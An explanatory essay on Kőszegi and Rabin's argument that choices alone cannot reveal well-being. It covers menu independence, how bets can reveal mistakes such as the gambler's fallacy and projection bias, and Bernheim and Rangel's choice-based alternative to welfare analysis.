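# Kőszegi and Rabin on inferring preferences from choices when people make mistakes

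## Why choices alone cannot show what makes people better off

In three papers published in 2007 and 2008, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, then both at the University of California, Berkeley, asked how much an observer can learn about a person's well-being from her choices. They concluded that choices alone can never show which situations make a person better off, even if the observer has unlimited data and the person never makes a mistake. But if the observer adds some modest assumptions, choices can show both what a person prefers and how she goes wrong in pursuing it. Some economists object that a theory of mistakes needs assumptions that nobody can check against behaviour. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that ordinary welfare economics needs such assumptions too, because choices alone are not enough even when people make no mistakes.

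Both parts concern revealed preference, the method of inferring what a person prefers from what she chooses, assuming that she chooses rationally. The idea goes back to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 wanted to define preference in terms of choice, without referring to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him that far, and the dominant view now seems to be that preferences are psychological states. The method remains central to welfare economics, which assesses how policies and institutions affect people's well-being.

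Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (*American Economic Review*, May 2007) outlines the whole argument in five pages. Their handbook chapter *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) develops the method for inferring mistakes. Their longer article *Choices, situations, and happiness* (*Journal of Public Economics*, 2008) contains the formal results.

The handbook chapter starts with a textbook case in which a person picks blueberries over huckleberries. An economist concludes that she will do the same in a similar situation, and that anyone choosing on her behalf should give her blueberries. The second conclusion needs the extra premise that her ranking of the two berries is the same whether she or someone else chooses. That premise is surely fine for berries, but her behaviour doesn't establish it.

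### Well-being and the choice set

The formal framework is small. A person faces a choice set X, the options open to her in a given situation, and the observer sees her choice from it, c(X). The well-being function h(x|X) measures how well off she is when she picks option x from choice set X. Her well-being in the situation as a whole, H(X), is then whatever she gets from the option she actually takes:

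H(X) = h(c(X)|X)

Kőszegi and Rabin see the task of welfare economics as comparing values of H. For instance, a smoking ban replaces the choice set {smoke, not smoke} with {not smoke}, and a welfare economist would ask which set has the higher H for the people affected.

Unusually, h depends on X, the set of available options, as well as on the option chosen. An apple may be less pleasant to eat when there is candy on the same plate, so h(apple|{apple}) and h(apple|{candy, apple}) may differ. Economists have usually ruled this out, and in doing so have conflated two assumptions that Kőszegi and Rabin separate.

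- **Rationality:** from every choice set X, the person picks the option x with the highest h(x|X).
- **Menu independence of welfare:** h(x|X) = h(x|Y) for any two choice sets X and Y that both contain x.

Rationality and menu independence together allow us to draw welfare conclusions from choices. Suppose a person picks x from {x, y}. By rationality, h(x|{x, y}) is greater than h(y|{x, y}). By menu independence, each value stays the same when the other option is removed, so h(x|{x}) is greater than h(y|{y}), or equivalently, H({x}) is greater than H({y}). If someone must impose one of the two options on her, it should therefore be x. Without menu independence, only the first inequality follows, because rationality applies only to options within one choice set. Policy questions nearly always require comparing one choice set with another.

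Choice data can test rationality and menu independence jointly. If both hold, extra options cannot change which of two things a person picks, but psychologists and marketing researchers have found many settings where they do. An economist must then either give up rationality in those settings or let h depend on the choice set, so the data refute only the combination of the two assumptions. Perfectly consistent choices would not establish menu independence either, because the person making them could still care a great deal about which options she had. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore classify menu independence as an ancillary assumption, meaning one about preferences or well-being that no choice data could confirm or refute but that is needed to get from choices to welfare.

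### The theorem

Suppose we have a complete record of what a person chooses from each set in a collection of choice sets, however large. For any set Z in the collection, there is a well-being function h under which all her choices are rational and H(Z) is greater than H(Y) for every other set Y in the collection.

To prove this, let h be 1 for the option she chose from each choice set and 0 for every other option in that set, which makes all her choices rational. Then add 2 to h for every option in Z. Her choice from Z is still the best one there, but H(Z) is now 3, while H is 1 for every other choice set.

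Kőszegi and Rabin rightly call the result trivial once stated. Choices fix the order of the options within each choice set, and that order stays the same if every option in the set becomes better or worse by the same amount. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, make the same point with utility functions. If we add to a person's utility any function W(X) that depends only on the choice set X, her behavior does not change. Her choices, however many we observe, therefore place no limit on how much her well-being differs between two situations with different choice sets.

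An extreme example brings out how much this permits. Suppose a person's well-being depends on the outcome she ends up with and on the set of outcomes she could have had, and suppose that

h(death|{death}) > h(cake|{cake, death}) > h(death|{cake, death})

where death is early and painful. Let the three values be 3, 2 and 1. Whenever she can have cake she takes it, since 2 is more than 1. An observer would see someone who avoids painful death at every opportunity, like everybody else. Yet she is best off, at 3, when death is her only option. The handbook chapter has a variant in which a planner must impose one outcome or the other. If h(death|{death}) is greater than h(cake|{cake}), the planner who wants to maximise her well-being should impose death, and her behaviour will never contradict this.

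Nobody should worry that such people exist. Kőszegi and Rabin recommend common sense here, or a return to menu independence, and they say that in many cases both of the usual assumptions are good enough approximations for the familiar methods to work well. They even regard revealed preference, with sensible ancillary assumptions, as the best scientific approach to well-being so far. Their point is that common sense about death, rather than her choices, rules out the strange preferences. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, made the related claim that standard economics has content no choice procedure can reveal.

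### Asking her to choose her situation

The natural reply is to let the person choose between the choice sets themselves, {death} and {cake, death}.

The observer learns nothing new when she chooses {cake, death} over {death}. If she chooses {death}, she gets death when she could have had cake, which is worth 1. If she chooses {cake, death} and eats the cake, she gets 2. Death is worth 3 only when she has no way to avoid it, and offering her the choice gives her a way.

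Adding further layers of choice does not reveal what makes people better off either. The theorem applies to any collection of choice sets, including collections whose members are sets of choice sets, or sets of those. Kőszegi and Rabin also consider people whose well-being depends only on what they get and what they could have got, not on the procedure for choosing. They prove that if two such well-being functions lead to the same choices in the simple setting, the functions also lead to the same choices under every more elaborate procedure.

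Some economists draw welfare conclusions from choices between sets of options. In a 2001 model of temptation by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, a person who would eat candy from {candy, apple} may still prefer, in advance, to face {apple} alone, and she is then counted as better off with {apple}. A person who keeps the larger set is counted as no worse off for having it. Kőszegi and Rabin doubt this last inference. Someone might be happier in a place without candy but never get rid of it, because doing so herself would make her feel weak and humiliated. Her choices would be the same as those of a person who just likes candy more than apples. The inference assumes that choosing one's options in advance is free of the feelings that choosing from them produces. Kőszegi and Rabin find this plausible when the real contrast is between planning for later and wanting something now, but it is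 a psychological assumption that cannot be inferred from the choices.

Bernheim and colleagues tried a more permissive model, in which a person picks a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish, and may have different feelings at each stage. An observer still cannot infer the value of the dish itself from her choices, however many stages are observed. The observer can infer it by assuming that the earliest stage carries no feelings of its own, but that assumption cannot be tested with data from those same stages.

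### Sharing and envy

The cases that matter in practice involve other people. Suppose a person always shares money with others when she can. She may enjoy having the chance to give, or she may give only to avoid feeling guilty and would be happier if the chance never came up. She makes the same choices either way, but a policy that removes opportunities to share hurts her if she enjoys giving and helps her if she gives only out of guilt.

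The same problem arises with envy. In experiments that Kőszegi and Rabin discuss, a majority of subjects choose an allocation such as ($11, $25), where the first figure is their own payment and the second goes to an anonymous stranger, over ($10, $10). They do not give up a dollar to avoid getting less than the stranger. But most people might be happier if someone simply handed them ($10, $10), and might reject it because they would feel even worse about taking $15 from a stranger. Their choice therefore does not show that getting less bothers them little.

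Kőszegi and Rabin show how far apart choice and well-being can drift by writing down a well-being function with two separate parts. Let f be how much a person likes an allocation in itself, and let g be a standard she feels bound to follow when she chooses. Her well-being from an option is

f(her option) − θ × (the highest g available − g of her option)

where θ is a positive number that measures how badly she feels about falling short of the standard. If θ is large enough, she always picks the option with the highest g. The penalty is then zero, and her actual well-being is just f. So g governs everything she does and f governs how well off she is, and the two can be any functions at all.

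For example, let g be the total money paid out and f be her own money minus a fifth of the amount by which she trails the other person. Then ($11, $25) has an f of 11 − 2.8 = 8.2, and ($10, $10) has an f of 10. With θ equal to 1, choosing ($10, $10) when ($11, $25) is available brings a penalty of 36 − 20 = 16 and leaves her at −6, so she takes ($11, $25) and ends up at 8.2. If ($10, $10) had been the only option, she would have ended up at 10. No choice between these allocations will show that she dislikes coming out behind.

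Other kinds of evidence do point towards envy. In a 1989 survey by George Loewenstein and colleagues, people reported less satisfaction with settlements that gave the other party more, even when their own share was the same. Later happiness surveys suggest that people are less satisfied when their neighbours are richer. Rabin co-wrote a 2002 paper that implicitly treated laboratory choices as the more reliable guide, a conclusion that he and Kőszegi now call unwarranted.

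Bernheim and colleagues later tested for the effect directly in an online experiment that about 2,800 people completed. Participants divided small sums with a partner, choosing for example between $2 each and $4 for themselves with nothing for the partner. In other rounds a computer picked the allocation. Participants rated seven feelings, including guilt, pride and financial satisfaction. The researchers used the participants' choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered to them, then converted the results into dollars. The same allocation was worth more to people when the computer had picked it, by an average of $1.03 for the less equal splits and $0.37 for the more equal ones. An observer who relied on the choices would therefore overestimate how much people gain when someone else imposes an equal split on them. When participants could see what else the computer could have picked,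 the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant $0.17 for the more equal splits but was still $0.76 for the less equal ones. The stakes were tiny, and the method needs an ancillary assumption of its own, that people weigh their feelings in the same way whether or not they make the choice. Still, the experiment is decent evidence that the act of choosing affects well-being in ordinary decisions.

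### Rationality is unobservable too

Each person in these examples does what is best for her within the set she faces, yet the observer still cannot rank her situations. Mistakes are a second reason that choices may not reveal welfare. A mistake is a choice that serves a person's own preferences worse than another available choice would have. If people make mistakes, c(X) may not be the best option even within X, so the observer loses the only comparison that rationality guaranteed, the one between the chosen option and the others in X.

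Choices cannot settle whether this second gap exists. Giving 1 to every chosen option and 0 to the rest made a whole record of choices rational. Swapping the numbers makes every choice from a set of two or more options a mistake, without changing the record. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that a perfect measure of happiness would not settle it either, because it could only measure how she feels with the option she took. Nobody observes how she would have felt had she picked something else from the same set.

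A fully rational model can reproduce any welfare conclusion drawn from a theory of mistakes. Suppose such a theory accounts for a person's choices and assigns a well-being level H(X) to each set of options X she might face. Define a new well-being function that gives her chosen option in each set the value H(X) and every other option H(X) − 1. Under this function she is fully rational, she makes the same choices, and her well-being from each set is still H(X). With different numbers, as Kőszegi and Rabin note in the 2007 paper, a rational model can match the behaviour and reverse the conclusion.

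Sometimes a choice can plausibly be explained either as a mistake or as what the person really wanted. People may move to richer neighbourhoods and be less happy there because they have lost local status. Perhaps they wrongly expected to go on comparing themselves with their old neighbours. Or perhaps they foresaw the loss and moved anyway, because letting envy guide their lives would have bothered them more.

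One can always find a rational model that fits people's choices, so finding one is not evidence against a theory of mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin would choose between the two by their psychological plausibility and how well they apply to new cases. They accept that the rational account is sometimes better, including in many cases where others see a mistake. They do not think it is better for a gambler who bets on tails because she thinks a run of heads has made tails "due". A rational model can reproduce her bets only by assuming that she likes betting on tails after heads and on heads after tails, and it needs another odd assumption to reach the same conclusion about her welfare. The theory that she misjudges the coin also gives some guidance about how she will bet in the future.

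## How bets can reveal a mistake and the preference behind it

A gambler's bets depend on both what she wants and what she believes, so an observer who suspects her of misjudging a coin must work out both. Kőszegi and Rabin start with a setting where they can infer how likely she thinks an event is from her bets on it while assuming little about her preferences, often little more than that she prefers more money to less. They then compare her belief with the true odds. If the two differ, either the assumption about her preferences is wrong or she is mistaken. When a mistake is the more plausible explanation, they look for a general theory of preferences and mistakes that explains these bets and as much other behaviour as possible.

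Such a theory often has to specify when people do not make mistakes, because their choices in those circumstances are the most direct evidence of what they want. The result is joint identification, in which the observer infers a person's preferences and mistakes together from the same choices. Many of the assumptions involved are ancillary, as menu independence was.

### Reading a belief from a bet

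The chapter's simplest case is a choice between two bets on the next flip of a fair coin. A bet on tails wins $1 with probability 0.45 if the coin lands tails, and a bet on heads wins $1 with probability 0.55 if it lands heads. Someone who thinks the coin is fair should bet on heads. If she bets on tails, she must think the chance of tails is above 55%, enough to make up for the lower probability of winning when the coin lands her way.

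One bet gives only a bound on how likely a person thinks an event E is. To find her exact belief, Kőszegi and Rabin adapt a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. The person names the highest price q, between 0 and 1, at which she will bet on E. A random draw then sets the actual price r.

- If r is below q, she holds a bet on E, which wins $1 with probability 1 − r if E happens.
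- If r is q or more, she holds a bet against E, which wins $1 with probability r if E does not happen.

Suppose she believes that E has probability p. She then thinks the bet on E wins with probability p(1 − r) and the bet against it wins with probability (1 − p)r. These equal p − pr and r − pr, so the bet on E is better exactly when p is greater than r. Naming q = p makes her switch bets at r = p, as she wants. Any other answer can only lower her chance of winning. If her belief is 0.55 and she names 0.65, a draw of r = 0.6 gives her the bet on E, which she thinks has a 22% chance of winning, instead of the bet against E, which she thinks has a 27% chance.

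The prize is always $1 or nothing, so her attitude to risk does not matter. She only has to prefer a higher overall chance of winning and value the dollar equally however the event and the draw turn out.

### The coin and the fruit

The 2007 paper uses ordinary bets. Each pair in the table lists what she gets if the next flip is heads, then what she gets if it is tails.

| She has just seen | Money bet she takes | Money bet she refuses | Fruit bet she takes | Fruit bet she refuses |
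|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads | ($85, $120) | ($120, $90) | (4 apples, 4 oranges) | (5 oranges, 5 apples) |
| Three tails | ($120, $85) | ($90, $120) | (4 oranges, 4 apples) | (5 apples, 5 oranges) |
| No flips | ($120, $90) | ($85, $120) | either bet with 5 fruits | either bet with 4 fruits |
| No flips | ($90, $120) | ($120, $85) | | |

After three heads she turns down a bet with the same top prize and a better second prize. Anyone who likes money would do that only if she thought tails more likely than heads. If she is also risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average payout, her choice puts a number on the belief. With p as her probability of tails,

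85(1 − p) + 120p > 120(1 − p) + 90p

which simplifies to 65p > 35, so p is above 35/65, or about 54%. After three tails, the same sum puts heads above 54%. When she has seen no flips, her two choices place tails somewhere between 46% and 54%. The pattern is the gambler's fallacy, the false belief that after a run of heads, tails is more likely on the next flip of a fair coin, and the reverse.

Suppose that after three heads she thinks the probability of tails is 0.6, and that an orange is worth 4 to her and an apple 1. A bet that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 16 = 11.2, and a bet that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11. She takes the first bet, giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges on the side she expects. With a coin she has not watched, the five-fruit bet is worth 12.5 and the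 four-fruit bet is worth 10, so she takes five. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that she likes oranges more than apples and will choose oranges when no coin is involved. Her bets reveal that preference even though, after three heads, she picks the bet that is worth less to her at the true odds.

The fruit bets alone would not have been enough. A second woman could have the opposite belief and taste, putting the chance of tails after three heads at 0.4 and valuing an apple at 4 and an orange at 1. The two fruit bets would also be worth 11.2 and 11 to her, so she would make the same choice. The money bets rule her out. With tails at 0.4, ($85, $120) is worth $99 and ($120, $90) is worth $108, so she would have taken the second bet. The observer can tell the two women apart only because he assumes that both prefer more money to less, and he can make no similar assumption about fruit.

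In their longer article, Kőszegi and Rabin say that a researcher who knows which mistakes people tend to make could guess the bettor's taste for oranges from the fruit bets alone. A researcher committed to the view that people choose rationally might instead conclude that the bettor prefers more fruit when the coin is fresh and less fruit after a streak.

Once the observer knows her mistake, he can also work out which situations are better for her. Suppose that in one situation she bets on the next flip of coin A, which has just landed heads three times, and can choose between ($120, $90) and ($85, $120). In the other, she bets on a new coin B, and her options are slightly worse, ($120, $89) and ($84, $120). She takes ($85, $120) on coin A, which is actually worth $102.50 on average, and ($120, $89) on coin B, which is worth $104.50, so she is better off with coin B. But if she could pick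 the coin herself, she might well pick A, because she puts the chance of tails at 0.6, which makes her bet on it look worth $106. (She makes this error whenever she puts the chance of tails above about 56%.) The observer would therefore be misled if he used her choice of coin to judge which situation was better for her, whereas in the earlier example he could learn nothing about this from the choice between {death} and {cake, death}. His ranking still relies on menu independence, since it assumes that she cares about the money she ends up with and not about which bets she could have had.

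Economists have since used this kind of inference on real data. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, describes how Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman studied school choice in New Haven. The district first tried to place each child at the school her family had ranked first, and those places were final, so a family that missed its first choice could find its second already full. A family's ranking therefore depended on both its preferences and its beliefs about its chances of admission. The researchers surveyed families about those chances, found large errors, and inferred preferences by assuming that each family had chosen the best ranking given its mistaken beliefs.

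If they had assumed that families knew the odds, they would have judged the district's system better than its main rival, in which no place is final until the end and families do best by ranking schools honestly. Once they allowed for the families' errors, they found the rival better. They used a survey instead of money bets to learn what families believed about the odds.

### Perhaps she likes betting against streaks

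A fully rational model can match any theory of mistakes, and it can match this one if she has a taste for betting against streaks. It can also reproduce the ranking of the two coins, but only if she is happier betting on a fresh coin than on one that has just come up heads.

If her tastes can shift with the last few flips, her wish for oranges on tails may also depend on the flips, so the observer cannot predict which fruit she would take from a bowl. If the observer instead attributes her bets to the gambler's fallacy, he can make predictions about that choice and about how she bets on other random processes. *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) lists field studies with evidence consistent with the fallacy in lotteries and other gambling, and in legal and lending decisions. It is hard to see how a liking for certain coin bets would explain the evidence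 from legal and lending decisions.

Their own experiments support the theory fairly well, though not cleanly. They rewarded 104 visitors to a Pittsburgh food court and 308 Berkeley students for accurate answers about simulated coin flips. On average, participants gave heads a 32% to 37% chance after nine heads in a row. For ten-flip sets, the students' average was 41% after two heads and 38% after five, so the 0.6 for tails in the fruit example is close to what they said on average. But the median answer was nearly always the correct 50%. Fewer than half the participants showed the fallacy, although it was far more common than the opposite error. An observer who inferred a particular woman's taste in fruit from the mistakes people generally make could easily be wrong, and would do better to look at her money bets.

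Two other results are more of a problem for the method. First, participants' bets on which of two sequences had come up more often were noisier and showed no statistically significant sign of the fallacy. Second, participants' beliefs were inconsistent. They thought that after nine heads, a tenth head was about half as likely as a tail, which implies that nine heads out of ten should be at least 20 times as common as ten out of ten. When asked about the totals directly, they gave answers that implied a ratio of about 10, which is correct.

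The wording of the question also mattered. When the food-court participants divided their probability among all eleven possible totals, they gave exactly five heads 20% on average. When they had only two categories, five heads or anything else, they gave it 39%. The correct probability is about 25%. A price or a bet may therefore reveal only what someone believes about one question put in one way. Kőszegi and Rabin's example mostly avoids this problem because the money and the fruit depend on the same next flip. The problem is more serious when a researcher assumes that a belief measured in one kind of problem also holds in another.

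### Bets on one's own behaviour

People can also be wrong about what they will do. In the handbook chapter's example, a person will later choose between exercise and television. Today the observer lets her attach a small payment to one of them, which she will receive only if she chooses it. If she attaches the payment to exercise and then watches television, she misses money she could have had, and she seems to have mispredicted her own choice. Kőszegi and Rabin need two conditions for this inference.

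- **The payment does not change her favourite option.** With a large enough payment, she might attach it to exercise as a bribe to herself, while fully expecting to be lazy without it. The observer can check this condition against her behaviour.
- **She would rather have the payment on the option she chooses than on one she doesn't.** Kőszegi and Rabin know of no type of preference that violates this, including preferences that involve temptation or change over time.

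Suppose someone always bets that she will exercise but always watches television, and would commit to exercise in advance if she could. The simplest explanation is that she wants her future self to exercise and overestimates her self-control. It is less clear what would be good for her. In a version where a penny is attached to either candy or an apple, Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that a person who wrongly expects to choose the apple would be better off with the penny on the candy. They leave open whether she would be better off with no candy at all.

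The method fails when the later choice is uncertain. Say she watches television 75% of the time, depending on how her day has gone, and still bets that she will exercise. She loses money on average, but the bet may be sensible because on some days the payment will get her to do the exercise she wanted to do anyway. The bet might also make television less tempting. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that they found no way to elicit beliefs in such settings. This is a major limitation, since few real choices are perfectly predictable. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) later studied one unpredictable choice, gym attendance. Their experiment with 1,248 people included a separate task designed to identify how inconsistent people were over time and how inconsistent they thought they were.

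Rabin returned to self-prediction with Ned Augenblick in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), which had 100 participants decide over seven weeks how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages. Koepcke (2022), who planned a follow-up, writes in *Choice Misprediction* that the tasks involved turning blurry Greek characters into English ones. Participants said how many tasks they wanted to do right away and on later dates, and predicted how many they would choose when a later date arrived.

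Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date. Economists summarise this present bias with a parameter β, which multiplies the weight people give to everything later than now, so 1 means no bias. Augenblick and Rabin estimated that β was 0.83 and that participants understood no more than 24% of their own bias, meaning they expected a β of about 0.96 or higher.

People seem to see the bias more clearly in others. In a similar online experiment, *Asymmetric Naïveté* estimates the actual β at 0.82, while participants' predictions implied 0.87 for other people and 1.03 for themselves. So the mistake is probably not simple ignorance that people put off unpleasant work. But people can also predict wrongly because they misjudge how long the work will take. Koepcke's planned experiment varies the length of the sentences to transcribe, to separate this error from errors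 about one's own choices.

### Hunger and craving

Kőszegi and Rabin also show how bets can reveal projection bias, which means underestimating how much one's preferences will change when one's state, such as hunger, changes. In their example, a person will choose between an appetizer and a full entree at some future date. If she is hungry today, she bets that she will choose the entree, and if she is full, she bets on the appetizer. Her eventual choice depends only on how hungry she is then, so her bet is wrong whenever her hunger differs between the two dates. In the extreme case, she expects to have exactly today's preferences even when she knows that her state will be different.

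The worry about self-bribery is weak here, even if her later choice is uncertain. A person might use a bet to push herself towards the lighter meal, but it is hard to think of a self-control problem that would make her push herself towards different meals depending on how hungry she is today.

An observer may be able to detect the bias without knowing anyone's state. Suppose a menu has 100 dishes and 1% of people end up choosing each one. Before choosing, each person can bet a small sum at even odds on which dish she will pick. If everyone bets, and the dishes they name turn out to be unrelated to the dishes they pick, then they were all confident in their predictions and 99% of them were wrong.

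Augenblick and Rabin found a milder form of projection bias in their transcription experiment. Participants wanted to do 4–12% fewer tasks when asked just after a bout of work than when asked just before it.

For addiction, Kőszegi and Rabin rely on a study of heroin addicts by Louis Giordano, George Loewenstein and colleagues. The 2002 paper they cite measured something else, and the results they describe match a 2007 paper by the same team with Gary Badger as first author. Jarrett (2007) reports in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* that the researchers followed 13 abstinent addicts for eight weeks while they took buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. The patients made real choices between cash and an extra dose, to be received in five days, when their next regular dose would be overdue. Patients who had just had a dose valued the extra one at a median of $35, while those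 who were waiting for a dose and craving it valued the extra one at $60. When the extra dose was available immediately, patients who were craving valued it at $75.

All 13 patients were choosing for the same future day, when they could expect to be short of the drug. They were also experienced addicts who had been through withdrawal. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that if even they underestimate craving, teenagers who have never been addicted may do so when they start smoking. This is a reasonable conjecture, but evidence from so few patients cannot establish it.

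The gap between $35 and $60 also does not by itself show which figure is the mistake. To identify it, Kőszegi and Rabin need to assume that there is some state in which a person correctly understands what she wants in each situation. With hunger, they assume that people understand their wants best while they are hungry. With impulsive consumption, they allow that people may judge more accurately when they don't feel the impulse. One could argue for either view of craving.

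Even with that assumption, her choices when hungry and her choices when full measure value on two separate scales, so they do not show whether an entree does more good when she is nearly full than an appetizer does when she is hungry. Projection bias also makes her own judgment of this unreliable. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore compare each dish with a good whose value does not depend on her state, such as retirement savings. If she would give up $9 of savings for the appetizer when hungry and $6 for the entree when nearly full, the appetizer does her more good.

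This seems fine for hunger but looks shakier for addiction. According to the review *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, a 2002 paper by Giordano and colleagues found that patients in withdrawal discounted both delayed money and delayed heroin more steeply than patients who had recently had a dose. Someone in withdrawal may therefore give up more of her savings for a dose partly because she cares less about savings at that moment.

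### When she already has a stake

The same difficulty affects bets on outside events. Kőszegi and Rabin would like to apply their method to small investors. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean found that these investors lose much of their return to the costs of frequent trading. They may trade because they enjoy it or because they think they can pick winners. If they would also bet that the stocks they buy will beat other stocks, the second explanation becomes much more likely.

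But an investor with money in the market is poorer after a crash, so an extra dollar is worth more to her then. Suppose she thinks the chance of a crash is 50%, and a dollar would be worth twice as much to her after one. In the pricing procedure, she would switch sides at a price of two-thirds, and an observer would wrongly conclude that she puts the chance at 67%. To correct for this, the observer would have to know how much more she values a dollar after a crash, which is part of her preferences.

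## Other ways to judge welfare when people err

An observer can be sure that someone has made a mistake and still not know what she wants. In the handbook chapter's hardest case, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic and would commit to that now if she could, but during labour she asks for one. Her prediction was clearly wrong, and Kőszegi and Rabin offer two explanations. If she has projection bias, she could not appreciate how bad the pain would be until she felt it, so her later choice is better for her. If she has weak self-control, she really wants to give birth without the anaesthetic but cannot go through with it once the pain is immediate, so holding her to her plan would be better for her.

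Kőszegi and Rabin take this seriously but don't think it is a new kind of problem. Economists often have several theories that fit the same facts, and they look for other behaviour that the theories predict differently. The chapter does not propose a test for this case, but we can derive one from the two theories. Suppose we ask a woman in labour what she would want at another birth some years away. If she has projection bias, her present pain will affect her answer and she will want the anaesthetic then too. If her problem is self-control, she will still plan to go without because the next birth is far off. She may also want the anaesthetic because she has learned how much labour hurts, so we should ask again a few months later. She should drift back towards her original plan if she had projection bias, but not if she had learned something.

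A policy that helps people with one weakness can hurt people with another, so it matters which explanation is right. Kőszegi and Rabin make this point about proposals meant to correct one mistake while doing little harm to rational people. A contract that let women give up the anaesthetic in advance might look harmless by that standard. It would help a woman with weak self-control, but a woman with projection bias would sign it and regret it.

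### When more predictions do not help

Some theories of mistakes make exactly the same predictions but have different implications for welfare. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives the example of present bias. When a person with a β of 0.8 who does not otherwise discount the future makes a decision, she gives this year a weight of 1 and each of the next three years a weight of 0.8.

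| | This year | Next year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that explain her choices | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| True weights if she is too drawn to the present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True weights if she is too anxious about the distant future | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Her choices are the same under both accounts of her true weights, but on the first she saves too little, and on the second she saves too much for the distant future. Bernheim lists several more interpretations, including one in which a patient "planner" and an impulsive "doer" bargain inside her head. He doubts that brain scans could establish which interpretation is right, since a scan can show that two systems are active but not which one represents her preferences.

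The childbirth case is easier in one respect, because projection bias and weak self-control do predict different behaviour. But even if a test suggested weak self-control, the observer would still have to assume that the woman judged her interests better when she made the plan than during labour.

### Welfare defined by choice

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid asking what a person really prefers by defining welfare in terms of her choices. They count option x as better for her than option y if she never chooses y when x is available.

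They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the choice set and d is an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect what a person chooses but that a planner would ignore when evaluating the options for her. Examples are when she chooses, how the options are presented, and which option is the default. (Ancillary conditions differ from Kőszegi and Rabin's ancillary assumptions.) x is better than y only if she never chooses y in any situation that counts and offers both.

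In the childbirth case, the ancillary condition is the time of choice. The woman rejects the anaesthetic during pregnancy and chooses it in labour, so the rule gives the planner no ranking of the two options. In other cases, the rule can still put limits on what an option is worth. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, imagines someone whose selling price for an object ranges from $3 to $5, depending on how the question is put. The rule implies that owning the object is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

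The rule's rankings also never form a cycle, with x better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. If they did, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, because a better option would always be available, but Bernheim and Rangel assume that she always chooses something. They prove that no other rule can rank more pairs of options without sometimes overruling a choice that counts.

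Bernheim and Rangel cite Kőszegi and Rabin's impossibility result to illustrate why it is hard to infer preferences from unusual choices. Bernheim calls the article "penetrating" and agrees that choices leave well-being completely undetermined without added restrictions. If welfare is defined by choice, there is no hidden quantity to infer. In the example of cake and painful death, cake is then better simply because the person never chooses death when cake is available.

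But they may not have avoided the assumptions they wanted to do without. Someone might always share money when she can, but only to avoid guilt. Under their rule, an equal split is better for her, so a planner should impose one, even if she would be happier with an unequal split imposed by someone else. In Bernheim's later experiment, people did value the same allocation more when a computer had picked it.

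Bernheim and Rangel consider including the chooser in the description of each option. The woman would then choose between "anaesthetic, chosen by me" and "no anaesthetic, chosen by me", while the planner would choose between "anaesthetic, chosen by the planner" and "no anaesthetic, chosen by the planner". Since she has never chosen between the planner's options, her choices would give him no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel therefore leave the conditions of choosing out of the description. Bernheim later acknowledges that this assumes people care about the experience of choosing only insofar as it affects what they choose. This assumption serves much the same purpose as menu independence, and it is an ancillary assumption by Kőszegi and Rabin's definition.

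One could reply that respecting people's choices is valuable in itself, whatever it does for their well-being. Bernheim mentions this defence, which avoids assuming that choice is a good guide to well-being but gives up on the question Kőszegi and Rabin were asking. Bernheim also mentions defences that do make this assumption, but admits that the support for treating consistent choices as a reliable guide to well-being comes largely from introspection.

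### Which choices count

Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to exclude some choices, mainly when the person misunderstood her options, perhaps because she overlooked something, remembered it wrongly or made a bad forecast. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out does not show that these visitors want to be hit.

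Under the exclusion rule, the analyst still needs to know whether the woman in the childbirth example misjudged the pain. If she underestimated it, he can discard her plan and rank the anaesthetic as better. If she understood it but lacked the willpower to follow her plan, both choices count and there is no ranking. He needs less than Kőszegi and Rabin do, though, because he only has to show that she misunderstood something, without modelling how. He can also admit that he doesn't know which choice to respect, whereas a theory of self-control would usually favour the plan.

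Letting her decide which of her choices should count does not help. She would have to decide before the birth, when she is as far from the pain as she was when she made the plan. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that a choice between choices is just another choice, and that giving it special authority would be arbitrary.

### Is the definition of a mistake circular?

Most studies implicitly define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences. Bernheim objects that this can easily become circular, because economists then infer those preferences from the choices they don't consider mistakes.

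Bernheim therefore distinguishes two kinds of judgment. A direct judgment is about outcomes that a person cares about for their own sake, and an indirect judgment is about the means to those outcomes. Suppose Norma likes bananas more than apples and apples more than pears. She picks a yellow box over a red one because she remembers bananas in the yellow box, but it contains pears and the red one contains apples. Her mistake is in her indirect judgment about the boxes, not in her direct judgment about fruit. Bernheim argues that economic research can show indirect judgments to be mistaken, but not direct ones.

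He defines a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood her options in a way that conflicts with the information she had, and if she would have chosen differently in a setting where she understood them. The definition does not mention true preferences, and an observer can check the first condition by asking Norma what she thinks is in the boxes.

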